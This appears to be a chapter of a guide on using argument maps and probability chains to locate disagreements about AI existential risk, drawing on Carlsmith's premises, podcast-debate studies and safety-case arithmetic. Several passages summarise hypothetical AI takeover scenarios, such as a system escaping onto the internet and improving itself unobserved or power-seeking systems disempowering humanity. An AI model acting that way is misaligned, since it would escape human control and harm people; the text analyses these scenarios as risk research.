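An official can use a likelihood ratio to decide how far a critic's dissent should change his view, but the argument's author can't answer the critic without knowing which step the critic disbelieves. Often the critic doesn't know either. An argument map, a diagram that shows which premises and objections bear on which claims, can help the critic find it. Each claim usually sits in a box, with arrows running from reasons to the claims they support. People have drawn such diagrams since the nineteenth century, but van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, credits much of their recent popularity to software that does most of the drawing.

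### Drawing the map

Most of the procedure comes from a critical thinking course at the University of Melbourne. Twardy taught the course and then described its rules in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*. The last step adapts the procedure to disagreement based on intuition.

1. Write the conclusion as one full sentence, with any date or quantity it depends on.
2. List the premises that the author states, with one claim in each box.
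3. Group the premises. Those that work only together share one arrow, and each independent reason gets its own.
4. Add the implicit premises, which the argument needs but does not state, and put them in brackets.
5. Attach each objection to the box it is against.
6. Ask the dissenter to work up from the bottom of the map and mark where her belief drops.

Even the first step, identifying the conclusion, is harder than it sounds. Twardy's students mapped a short newspaper letter about the theory that Shakespeare was Italian because almost half his plays are set in Italy. Its writer asked whether Isaac Asimov, whose novels are mostly set in space, was a Martian. The students disagreed strongly about the letter's argument and even its conclusion. "AI will be a catastrophe" is at least as ambiguous, since it could mean human extinction or Carlsmith's scenario, in which humanity permanently loses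 power by 2070. A dissenter may reject one and accept the other.

Twardy found that students most often went wrong at the third step. "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal" together form one reason for thinking that Socrates is mortal, because neither supports the conclusion alone. Drawing them with separate arrows would imply that if one were false, the other would still be enough.

How the premises are grouped determines how much an objection weakens the case. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) maps the arguments of two computer scientists who appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast. Yann LeCun gave three separate arguments that catastrophic risks from AI are manageable. Roman Yampolskiy's premises formed a single argument that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. As mapped, Yampolskiy's argument fails if one premise is false, while a critic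 who refutes one of LeCun's arguments still has to answer the other two.

Two rules that Neil Thomason devised for the Melbourne course help people find implicit premises. The Rabbit Rule is that every important term in a conclusion must appear in each reason for it, so each reason for a conclusion about rabbits must mention rabbits. The Holding Hands rule is that every important term in a premise must appear again, either in another premise of the same reason or in the conclusion. A term that appears only once usually means that a premise is missing.

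Twardy's example is an argument that Australia should open safe injecting rooms for heroin users because such rooms have reduced deaths in other countries. The argument depends on an unstated premise that Australia is similar to those countries in the ways that matter. A safety case that relies on test results needs a similar premise, that the tests resemble real use in the ways that matter. A reviewer who accepts every result in a cyber safety case and still feels uneasy should check that premise early.

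The rules check only the words, so an argument can pass both even if a word changes meaning partway through. For example, nothing is better than a steak, and a crust of bread is better than nothing, so a crust of bread is better than a steak. Here the word that changes meaning is "nothing". In an argument about AI, "power" can shift in the same way, from the ability to get things done to authority over people.

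In the last step, the dissenter asks whether she would believe each claim if everything beneath it were true. If she accepts all the premises under an arrow but not the claim above them, a premise is probably missing and she should go back to the fourth step.

Mapping is slow. Twardy took more than an hour to map an argument of David Hume's that he already knew well, and he estimated that any two-paragraph argument would take at least half an hour. Someone who disagrees with a long report should therefore map one branch at a time, starting with the one that seems least believable.

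### One branch of a risk argument

Suppose a reader responds "this just won't happen" to a short risk argument from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. According to the argument, people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, and will not work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. The systems will be highly competent and so gain the power to achieve their goals. AI systems will therefore control most of the future and direct it against human interests.

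The Rabbit Rule exposes two gaps. The claim that the systems will be competent does not mention power, and the claim that they will have the power to achieve their goals does not mention control of the future. The table fills both gaps and adds the reader's answers.

| Claim | Stated or implicit | Reader's answer |
|---|---|---|
| People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own | Stated | Yes |
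| People will not make those goals compatible with human welfare | Stated | Unsure |
| The systems will be highly competent | Stated | Yes |
| Highly competent systems gain the power to achieve their goals, even if people resist | Implicit | No |
| The systems will gain the power to achieve their goals | Stated; follows from the two claims above | Only if competence brings power |
| Systems with that power will control most of the future | Implicit | Yes |
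| Conclusion: AI systems will control most of the future and direct it against human interests | Stated | Only if competence brings power |

Her belief drops at the premise that competence brings power. Her objection has changed from "This just won't happen" to "being much more competent than people is not enough to gain power over them". AI Impacts lists almost the same counterargument, that there are many forms of power and competence may not beat all the others in time. The author can now reply with evidence about how competence turns into power, which he could not do when she only disbelieved the conclusion.

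A person who supplies an implicit premise can easily make it too strong. Twardy's students, mapping an argument about cognitive bias, often supplied the premise "People see what they expect", which describes delusion. If the premise here were that any system more competent than people gains power, the reader could refute it by pointing out that the cleverest people rarely run countries. The author needs only the weaker premise that a large enough advantage brings power if it lasts long enough. If the reader accepts this, her doubt moves to the claim about competence, which now has to mean that AI systems will have an advantage that large for that long. This gives her a definite question about how AI will develop.

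The objection also needs a mechanism, so the reader should say what would stop the systems. Twardy complained that students often objected only that "maybe this could happen", without suggesting why, how or how likely it was. LeCun's mechanism is that many groups will build AI at the same time, so people can use the good systems against any that go rogue. This relies on the implicit premise that the good systems would win before the rogue ones did irreversible harm. Yampolskiy rejects that premise because he thinks an existential risk allows no second chance.

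The reader and the author now disagree about whether some AI systems could stop others in time. Researchers can study part of this question today by testing how reliably one system detects and blocks another's misbehaviour.

### Why to start with the unstated premises

Koçak and colleagues, who work at business schools, studied where people's arguments about AI risk diverge. They used the first 493 episodes of Fridman's podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then broke each summary into conclusions and premises. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions from 364 guest appearances, and each conclusion typically had about five premises.

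For 76% of the conclusions, at least one supporting premise was implicit. The models inferred these premises by assuming that each speaker meant to be coherent. They also sorted all the premises into five types: claims about present or past facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgments.

The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory and looked for the premises responsible. The researchers called a disagreement a root if it did not depend on any other. Four of the seven disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy would disappear if they agreed on whether AI capabilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. A dissenter who has marked several boxes can apply the same test by asking which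 doubts would remain if she changed her mind about one of the others.

| Type of premise | Left implicit, all topics | Share of premises, existential risk | Share of root disagreements, existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 9% | 39% | 19% |
| Forecast | 5% | 11% | 26% |
| Cause | 32% | 29% | 40% |
| Definition | 40% | 5% | 4% |
| Value judgment | 43% | 17% | 11% |

Causes and forecasts together account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements over existential risk, far more than their share of the premises. Values account for only 11%, and they were also not the main source of disagreement in a long exchange between concerned and sceptical forecasters. For jobs, forecasts alone account for 48% of the root disagreements. In the debate about AI companions, only a quarter of the opposing pairs were real contradictions, and values and definitions seemed to matter more, though the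 sample was too small to be sure.

The 76% figure does not show that people usually disagree about unstated premises, since all three root disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy were about things they had said aloud. But unlike a podcast guest, someone who doubts the conclusion on intuition has already read the stated premises and found nothing wrong with them, so the step she objects to is more likely to be one the author left out.

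The table also suggests that a dissenter looking for a missing premise should first try an unstated claim that one thing leads to another, as with competence and power. Causes were the most common source of disagreement, and speakers left almost a third of their causal premises unstated. They left values and definitions unstated even more often, but seldom disagreed about them when discussing existential risk. They nearly always stated their forecasts, so a disputed forecast will usually be on the page.

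Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the investor Ray Dalio disagreed partly over such a premise. Both expected automation to eliminate jobs, but Altman thought the change would make society richer and was no cause for concern, while Dalio wanted governments to treat it as an emergency. Dalio's view relied on a causal premise he never stated, that the resulting inequality will not correct itself without deliberate policy.

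In the study, pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones had 5.47. Someone who rejects the pessimists' case because it has too many steps therefore has almost as much reason to reject the optimists' case.

Two doctoral students checked the models' work on 30 of the summaries. In an early version, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments. By June 2026, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented. This is good evidence that the models extracted arguments faithfully from the summaries, but the students did not check the later sorting of disagreements. Nobody asked the speakers whether they accepted the premises the models had supplied. One host also chose the guests, and what the guests said may differ from their private reasons.

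### Published maps of AI risk

A dissenter who cannot find the missing premise can look for it in someone else's argument map. *Why They Disagree* catalogues 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic causal stories about existential risk. The most common optimistic story, told by ten speakers, was that AI has no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Another was that AI systems lack the drive to dominate because people design them, whereas human drives evolved. The most common pessimistic story, told by twelve speakers, was that a superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. Some of the interviews date from 2018, so a reader who borrows an objection should check that it still applies. The claim that progress is narrow and gradual was much easier to defend then than now.

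The most extensive map is probably *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), which expanded an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. It covers the possible routes to human-level machine intelligence, how suddenly progress might come, whether trained systems could develop goals of their own, what safety research could achieve and how people might lose control. An arrow from one claim to another means learning about the first should change the estimate of the second, even if the first doesn't cause the second.

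The map begins with analogies and prior beliefs about AI, which most step-by-step arguments leave out. This makes it particularly useful to people who disagree because of a general belief that the world changes slowly. A reader who thinks of AI as another new technology can trace which later claims that belief affects, such as the speed of progress, and which it doesn't.

Other maps serve narrower purposes. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses fault trees, which engineers draw to show the combinations of failures that would cause an accident. It covers only AI that repeatedly improves itself, so someone who doubts that this will happen can reject every path in it. AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* is a spreadsheet that matches similar claims from different authors. A reader can use it to check whether the step she rejects appears in one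 author's argument or several, although its compilers warn that the matches are inexact.

Language models can now do some of the work of drawing argument maps. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) describes a system that turns written arguments, including Carlsmith's, into an argument map and then into a network of probabilities. Meyer reported that this takes minutes instead of weeks, but called the extraction imperfect and the validation preliminary. A dissenter could use such a map as a first draft, but she should still place the implicit premises herself, because she discovers what she doubts by deciding where they belong.

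No standard argument map exists for AI risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, still lists the structure, scope and validation of risk models among the field's open questions.

### Evidence that mapping helps

The evidence for argument mapping comes mainly from university courses. Philosophers at Monash University accepted a challenge to compare their teaching with Melbourne's. Students at both universities took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test before and after their courses, and Melbourne's students improved far more. Twardy, who was at Monash, suspected that the enthusiasm of Tim van Gelder, who had developed the Melbourne method, explained most of the difference, so he went to Melbourne and took over the lectures. His first-year class of about 135 improved by 0.72 standard deviations, compared with about 0.8 under van Gelder and about 0.3 in typical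 courses elsewhere. A gain of 0.72 would take an average student to about the 76th percentile of the original class.

The result makes it unlikely that the gains depended on one charismatic teacher. But Twardy had no control group, and the courses he compared differed in their students, material and amount of practice, as well as in their use of maps.

On his blog, van Gelder has claimed gains of about 0.8 standard deviations semester after semester. He says other teachers who try the method usually get weaker results because they leave out the heavy practice it requires. He may be right, but this explanation makes his claim hard to refute, because he can attribute almost any disappointing result to too little practice.

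In 2015 van Gelder pooled 26 before-and-after studies and found an average gain of about 0.7. The 15 courses that used mapping most intensively averaged 0.85. Students gain only about 0.11 in a semester from being at university, which is too little to explain these results. But the intensive courses also set more homework and had teachers who were better at mapping, and either could account for some of the extra gain. Van Gelder acknowledged that nobody had run a large randomised trial.

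Teaching critical thinking by any method helps a little. Abrami and colleagues reviewed 341 of the better-designed studies and found an average benefit of 0.30 standard deviations, according to TUM Clearinghouse's *Critical thinking as an instructional goal*. Combining discussion, realistic problems and mentoring worked best, with a benefit of 0.57. These figures are not directly comparable with van Gelder's, because his are before-and-after gains, which include any improvement that would have happened without the course.

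*The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (2011), a controlled trial in Galway, divided 81 psychology students into a group that learned mapping, a group that learned hierarchical outlining and a control group. After eight weeks, the mapping group scored higher than the control group on evaluating arguments and on inductive reasoning. The outlining group also beat the control group on two skills, and the mapping and outlining groups did not differ significantly. With only about 27 students in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate difference. Still, it suggests that the benefit may come from setting out an argument's structure in any form, so a dissenter who dislikes diagrams can reasonably use an indented list.

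*Charting the field* (2025) reviewed 45 studies of argument diagrams in higher education and concluded that strong evidence was still scarce. Twenty-six of the studies had fewer than 50 participants, and 34 were quasi-experiments, which compare groups without assigning people to them at random. The review called for large randomised trials and noted that beginners often struggle to link claims correctly.

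None of these studies tested whether mapping makes judgments about risk more accurate. A typical question on the California test asks what must follow from a rule about who eats out when Mark is late for dinner. Getting better at such questions may help someone notice a missing premise, but it does not show that her estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe will improve. The participants were also students, so the results are weak evidence about whether mapping would help a safety reviewer with twenty years' experience. The best reason to map a disputed argument is that it takes an hour or two and can turn a vague disagreement into a specific one, but the finished map is no reason to trust the dissenter's judgment more.

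### How a map can mislead

The Rabbit Rule helps a mapper find missing premises within a reason, but a map can still look complete while omitting a whole line of reasoning that nobody thought of. A map of the Castle Bravo designers' calculation, for example, would have had no box for the reaction they overlooked. In a safety case, the mapper can partly guard against this by adding the implicit premise that no other route to serious harm exists. A reviewer who feels that the developer must have missed something can then mark that premise, and the developer has to say how he searched for other routes.

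The dissenter may also invent an objection because the map seems to require one. Twardy saw students treat mapping as a game of "Boxes-and-Arrows", following the rules without thinking about the argument. An intuitive dissenter is especially likely to invent an objection, since she began without a reason and someone is now asking her for one. She can test an objection by imagining that the author has answered it completely. If she would still disbelieve the conclusion just as firmly, the objection was not the source of her doubt, and she should say so before the author spends time answering it.

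Some objections explain a belief without giving a reason to think it false. Twardy's students often confused reasons with explanations, for instance by offering a theory as a reason to believe the experiments that supported it. Dissenters make a related mistake when they object that people have always feared new machines. This might explain why an author finds a catastrophe plausible, but it doesn't contradict any premise on the map.

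The hardest doubts to place on the map are about the whole approach. The investor Marc Andreessen argued on the podcast that claims about AI wiping out humanity are untestable and therefore speculation, not science. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that AI could kill everyone, had described how a system might find security flaws, escape onto the internet and improve itself unobserved. Andreessen doubted that a story of this kind could count as evidence at all, rather than disputing any one step in it. Koçak and colleagues had the same difficulty because their five types had no separate place for disputes about what counts as good evidence. They generally classed these disputes as value judgments, which they acknowledged was a limitation of their method.

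Such a doubt needs its own map, concluding that this kind of argument should not change anyone's credence. The main premises of Andreessen's map would be that arguments for existential risk make no testable predictions and that claims without testable predictions are mere speculation. Yudkowsky could dispute the first premise by pointing to parts of his story that people can test, such as whether AI systems can find security flaws. The second premise would apply equally to confident predictions that advanced AI will be safe, so a dissenter who relies on it has to give those up too. If she cannot state her doubt even this precisely, the official can still weigh it with the likelihood-ratio test.

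Sometimes the dissenter completes the map, accepts every box and still does not believe the conclusion. She may doubt several premises slightly, but none enough to mark it. Six premises that each seem 80% likely, given the ones before, have only about a 26% chance of all being true. Marks on a map cannot show this kind of doubt, so she has to put a probability on each step.

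## Checking the probabilities along a chain of premises

A reader who accepts every step in an argument map may still disagree with its author about the probabilities. To check, she can write down how likely she thinks the conclusion is, then assign her own probability to each step and multiply them. If the product matches her first estimate, she can tell the author which of her probabilities differ from his. If it doesn't, either her beliefs conflict with each other or she thinks the conclusion could come true in ways the argument doesn't list.

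The multiplication itself is sound. For three premises, the chance that all of them are true is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

and this holds for any three claims. Mistakes come from the probabilities people put into the formula, or from taking its result as the answer to a different question.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver reached that figure by listing six stages that Trump had to pass, from "Free-for-all" to "Endgame", and giving him at most a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at about 75%.

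Yudkowsky used this forecast to illustrate what he named the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a figure that is far too small. He attributed the low figure to three mistakes.

The first and most serious mistake is failing to condition on the earlier steps. A candidate who has won four contests he was expected to lose is probably stronger than the experts thought, so his chances in the fifth are better than they looked at the start. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had imagined Trump entering the later contests as the same candidate he was in August 2015. Even people who know the rule find it hard to follow, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than witnessing one.

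Suppose an official thinks advanced AI is equally likely to turn out easy or hard to control, and that a disaster requires three safeguards to fail. Each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing if control is easy and a 70% chance if it is hard, which averages 40%. Multiplying the three 40% chances gives 6.4%. But if the first safeguard fails, control is probably hard, so the second now has about a 63% chance of failing. If both fail, the third has about a 69% chance. With the same beliefs about AI, the correct chance that all three fail is therefore about 17%, nearly three times the first answer.

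The second mistake is ignoring other routes to the outcome. Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives only the chance that events follow the listed path. Carlsmith acknowledged that his 5% was a lower bound for this reason. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in his second premise. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that did not fit his premises.

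The third mistake is giving every step a middling probability. If a reader gives each step 80%, the combined probability is 33% for five steps, 11% for ten and about 1% for twenty, whatever the argument is about. A forecaster needed to give Trump about a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates, and then an 80% chance of winning the convention, to match the markets in March 2016. Yudkowsky pointed out that such figures sound overconfident, especially to people who have read a lot about overconfidence. He added that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

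#### Whether it is a fallacy

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities was conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He resented the suggestion of bias because he would have loved cryonics to work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* he argued that two failures cannot show whether a method generally helps or hurts.

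Kaufman was right about that. Silver's forecast is weak evidence even as a single case, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. But a commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how hard it is to condition properly. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that a body would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that did happen, one simple explanation would be that cryonics had become a large, successful industry, which would also make someone more likely to develop the technology for revival. Kaufman had about 30 probabilities, and he would have had to reconsider each one given all those before it.

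### The opposite error

People who don't multiply the probabilities tend to overrate detailed stories. Each added detail must also be true, so it can only lower the probability of the whole story, but it often makes the story easier to believe. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy.

In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that even professional forecasters can judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although the combined outcome cannot happen unless relations are suspended.

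Either side of the AI debate can make this mistake. A vivid story about a system escaping onto the internet can make catastrophe seem too likely, and one about regulators stepping in just in time can make safety seem too likely. Carlsmith warned that using very few premises, or estimating the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to be true. A low product therefore doesn't prove that someone has committed the multiple-stage fallacy. The reader has to check whether each step could easily fail once the earlier ones had happened. If it could, it belongs in the chain with a probability well below 100%.

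### A five-stage estimate

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. He estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with people's, will kill or disempower humanity. The table shows the probabilities for his five stages and how the result changes if a reader raises each of the middle three by 20 percentage points.

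| What has to happen, given the stages above | His figure | Running product | Raised figure | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align them | 30% | 27% | 50% | 45% |
| Better alignment methods fail too | 30% | 8.1% | 50% | 22.5% |
| No near miss leads people to shut the systems down | 40% | 3.2% | 60% | 13.5% |
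| The systems are capable of disempowering everyone | 80% | 2.6% | 80% | 10.8% |

The raised figures make the risk about 11%, four times as high. Raising only one of the three would take it to about 4%. A reader can therefore find 2.6% absurdly low even if none of her figures is very far from his.

In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused Bentham's Bulldog of the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had already answered this charge in his review, writing that he was explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages. He thought a candidate who had passed Silver's first three stages would very probably pass the rest, whereas misaligned agents might still fail to kill everyone even without a warning.

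Harms replied that people can say they are conditioning without having done it, and the third stage supports him. Bentham's Bulldog expected better methods to work partly because developers could steer the systems with reinforcement learning, which rewards the behaviour they want. But the third stage arises only if ordinary training, which already relies on such rewards, has failed, so he had counted the same reason for optimism twice. Harms suggested merging the stages for ordinary training and better methods into one with a 91% chance of success, which is the chance that at least one of them works if each has a 70% chance in turn. Someone who accepted 70% twice might well hesitate to say she was 91% sure that alignment would work.

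Harms also listed routes that the five stages leave out. A person could use an obedient superintelligence to commit an atrocity, a single rogue system could hold humanity hostage even if most systems were aligned, and people could gradually lose power to AI competitors. The first mostly concerns what the 2.6% covers, since Bentham's Bulldog gave misuse a separate 8%. The 2.6% is therefore only a small part of his estimate of the total danger from AI.

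Harms then used the same kind of reasoning himself to argue that people were unlikely to shut AI down after a near miss. He listed five things that would have to happen: the AI has to be frightening, people have to notice, they have to unite against it, they have to win, and they have to ban the technology more or less permanently. He quoted Bentham's Bulldog's remark that five steps at 80% each come to only about one in three. But these steps tend to occur together, because people will already have noticed an incident frightening enough to unite governments, so one in three may be too low for the same reason that 2.6% may be.

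Middling probabilities can also exaggerate a danger. Harms gave the example of someone who reasons that humanity must survive superintelligence every year for a century and picks 99% for each year because it sounds reasonable. That implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

Harms was right about the double counting, but correcting it still leaves the estimate far from his. If the chance of failure at the third stage rises from 30% to 50%, the overall estimate is still only 4.3%. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how well current training methods work, which Harms thought was the hardest part to resolve.

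### The same arithmetic in a safety case

Long chains also lower confidence in safety cases. Barrett and colleagues calculated this for a small part of the cyber inability argument, the claim that the developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three sub-claims support it:

- Monitoring detects every new attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days of that.
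- The system goes offline within one day of the safety case failing.

Each sub-claim depends on its evidence and on a side-claim that justifies relying on that evidence. One more side-claim links the three sub-claims to the conclusion, which makes seven components in all.

The product method multiplies together the confidence in each component. The sum-of-doubts method subtracts each component's doubt from 100%, where 99% confidence means a doubt of 1%. For 95% confidence overall, seven equally reliable components need 99.27% each by the product method and 99.29% by the sum of doubts. Barrett and colleagues thought 99.3% would be extremely difficult to reach for any of these claims, and this fragment is only part of a much larger case. With 50 components, each would need about 99.9%.

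The two methods differ more when confidence is low. Barrett and colleagues also tried illustrative figures of 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence behind the three sub-claims, with some further doubt about the side-claims. The product method gave about 20% for the whole fragment. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero.

The product method assumes that the claims are independent, meaning that learning one is true does not change the probability of the others. Barrett and colleagues stated this assumption but doubted that it held, because the same staff, budget and research might support monitoring, revision and shutdown. They also listed independence as an assumption of the sum-of-doubts method, but its lower bound does not need it. The chance that at least one claim is false cannot be greater than the sum of their separate chances of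 being false, regardless of how the claims are related.

A reviewer can use this to see how much the independence assumption matters. If the three sub-claims have probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, and we ignore the side-claims, the chance that all three are true is at least 30%. It is at most 60%, the probability of the least likely sub-claim. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance is 43%. If they tend to hold or fail together, it is probably between 43% and 60%.

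Both methods penalise thoroughness, because a developer who writes down an assumption and gives it a 98% probability gets a lower score than one who makes the same assumption silently. The creators of the framework that Barrett and colleagues used suggest raising the score by hand to compensate, but this is subjective. A low score also doesn't mean that harm is likely. A reviewer who feels that 20% is far too pessimistic may be right about the system and still have good reason to ask for a better case.

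### Four checks, in order

The reader should estimate the conclusion's probability directly and write it down before she multiplies the premises' probabilities, because seeing the product will influence her guess. She also has to estimate the same event that the chain describes. In Carlsmith's argument, that event is a catastrophe by 2070 in which all six premises are true, which is narrower than "AI goes badly wrong".

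Next, she should restate the argument with fewer premises and then turn it round, so that it argues for the opposite conclusion. Carlsmith's appendix does both. His shorter version has three steps:

| Carlsmith's shorter argument (by 2070) | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 35% that it does not |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 35% | 65% that they are not |
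| Deployed systems disempower humanity, and this is an existential catastrophe | 20% | 80% that this does not happen |
| Result | about 5% | about 95% |

The two columns are mathematically equivalent, but they can feel very different. Someone who readily gave 20% in the last step may hesitate to say she is 80% sure humanity would be all right even if people could build these systems and safe ones were much harder to make. If she hesitates, 20% was too low for her. Merging steps can have the same effect. Harms wanted to replace Bentham's Bulldog's stages with two questions, whether people build superintelligence and whether things turn out fine if they do. Bentham's Bulldog's figures commit him to 97% on the second, and he should ask himself whether he is that confident.

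Carlsmith deliberately made his numbers consistent across the versions of the argument, so their agreement is not independent support for 5%. He found the cross-checking somewhat helpful but doubted that it removed much bias, because he was already used to thinking in six premises. A reader will learn more by assigning probabilities to the short version before seeing the long one.

The third check is to list other routes to the outcome. The reader should also ask whether the chain runs in the right direction. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland argued that Carlsmith's framing may bias people towards low estimates. That framing treats the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when people might instead need to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If reaching that state takes four achievements, each 80% likely given the ones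 before, the chance of success is 41% and the risk is 59%. Multiplying middling probabilities makes the end of a long chain unlikely, so the estimated risk is low if the chain leads to disaster and high if it leads to safety. To choose between these framings, the reader has to decide what would happen if people made no special effort, and much of the disagreement about AI risk is over that question.

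Finally, she should vary each number and see how far the answer moves. Being certain of either Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build, or his fifth would raise his 5.1% only to 12.8%. Certainty about any other single premise would leave the total below 8%. A reader who thinks the risk is 30% must therefore disagree with him about more than one premise, though a sceptic can get close to zero by rejecting just one. When Carlsmith used low estimates for all six premises, the result was about 1%, and with high estimates it was about 40%.

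This check also helps to locate a disagreement between people. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report, and he published their figures in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
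| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. It disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, whose combined probability is 42% on their figures and 21% on his. The combined probability of the last three is 0.5% on their figures and 25% on his. Arguing with them about whether people will build dangerous systems would therefore be a waste of time. The largest difference is over whether $1 trillion of damage would grow into a complete loss of human power. Carlsmith regarded the sixth premise as largely a question of ethics, and gave the superforecasters' figure for it less weight.

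### Whether breaking an estimate into parts improves it

Experiments on estimating a quantity in parts give mixed results. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong compared people who guessed an unfamiliar quantity directly with people who estimated its parts and multiplied them. Estimating the parts improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but often made estimates of other quantities worse.

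Uncertainty about an AI catastrophe gives only modest support for multiplying probabilities. Someone who estimates a large quantity in parts may guess one part too high and another too low, so the errors partly cancel. But if a reader avoids high probabilities at every step, all her errors lower the product. The experiments also used questions with known answers, so they cannot show how well people estimate the probability of each unprecedented event in a series, given the earlier ones.

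Kaufman offered a more favourable example from marketing, where companies often estimate what share of people will complete each step towards a purchase, then multiply the shares to get the overall rate. He reported that this works much better than guessing the overall rate directly, though he gave no measurements. Marketers can learn from thousands of earlier customers, whereas nobody has a record of how often power-seeking AI escalates.

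The superforecasters' overall probability that all six premises are true was 1%, five times the product of their median probabilities for the individual premises. This gap is not direct evidence of the multiple-stage fallacy, because multiplying group medians can mislead even when every individual is consistent. Suppose three forecasters judge a two-step argument. One gives the steps 10% and 90%, another gives them 90% and 10%, and the third gives both 10%. The median for each step is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%, yet two of the three forecasters would get 9% from their own numbers. Testing for the fallacy requires comparing each person's direct estimate with that person's own product. Good Judgment's survey asked reviewers whether the two differed and in which direction, and Carlsmith linked to the individual reviews.

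### What a gap between the two estimates shows

Suppose a reader directly estimates the conclusion's probability at 1%, but multiplying her probabilities for the premises gives 10%. She cannot keep both figures, because a valid argument's conclusion is at least as likely as all its premises together. A gap in the other direction may be harmless. If her direct estimate is 10% and multiplying gives 1%, she may believe the other 9 percentage points come from ways the conclusion could be true without the full chain, and she should be able to name some of them. If she can't, or if both figures were for the same narrow event, she has probably made one of the three mistakes in the multiple-stage fallacy.

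The gap does not show which estimate is wrong. Her direct estimate may reflect a habit of assuming things turn out fine, or it may draw on knowledge she did not use in any of the steps. The product may be too low because she conditioned badly on the earlier premises, or too high because she accepted the author's figures out of politeness. Averaging the two estimates would hide the problem. She should revise whichever figure she has less reason to believe. For example, a penetration tester might keep her probability for a step about network security and give up her guess about whether civilisation will survive.

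She can also work out how large a change would close the gap. To bring a five-step product down from 10% to 1%, she would have to cut every probability by more than a third, for example from 80% to 50%. If she rechecks each step and finds cuts of that size reasonable, her disagreement was about the numbers, and she can now give the author her own. If she would not cut any of them nearly that far, she should either raise her direct estimate or check whether her doubt comes from something the chain leaves out.

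A close match between a reader's direct estimate and the product of her five probabilities doesn't show that either figure is accurate. If she already knows what result she wants, she can easily choose probabilities that produce it, and she may do so without noticing. Both estimates then come from the same intuition, and an official who hears them should count them as one piece of evidence.

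## Turning a doubt into a defeater

Once a reviewer has found the step she doubts and checked her own probabilities, she can state her objection in a form the argument's author has to answer. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater. It takes more work to write than "I don't believe it", but the author can investigate it and other people can see how he dealt with it.

### Three kinds of defeater

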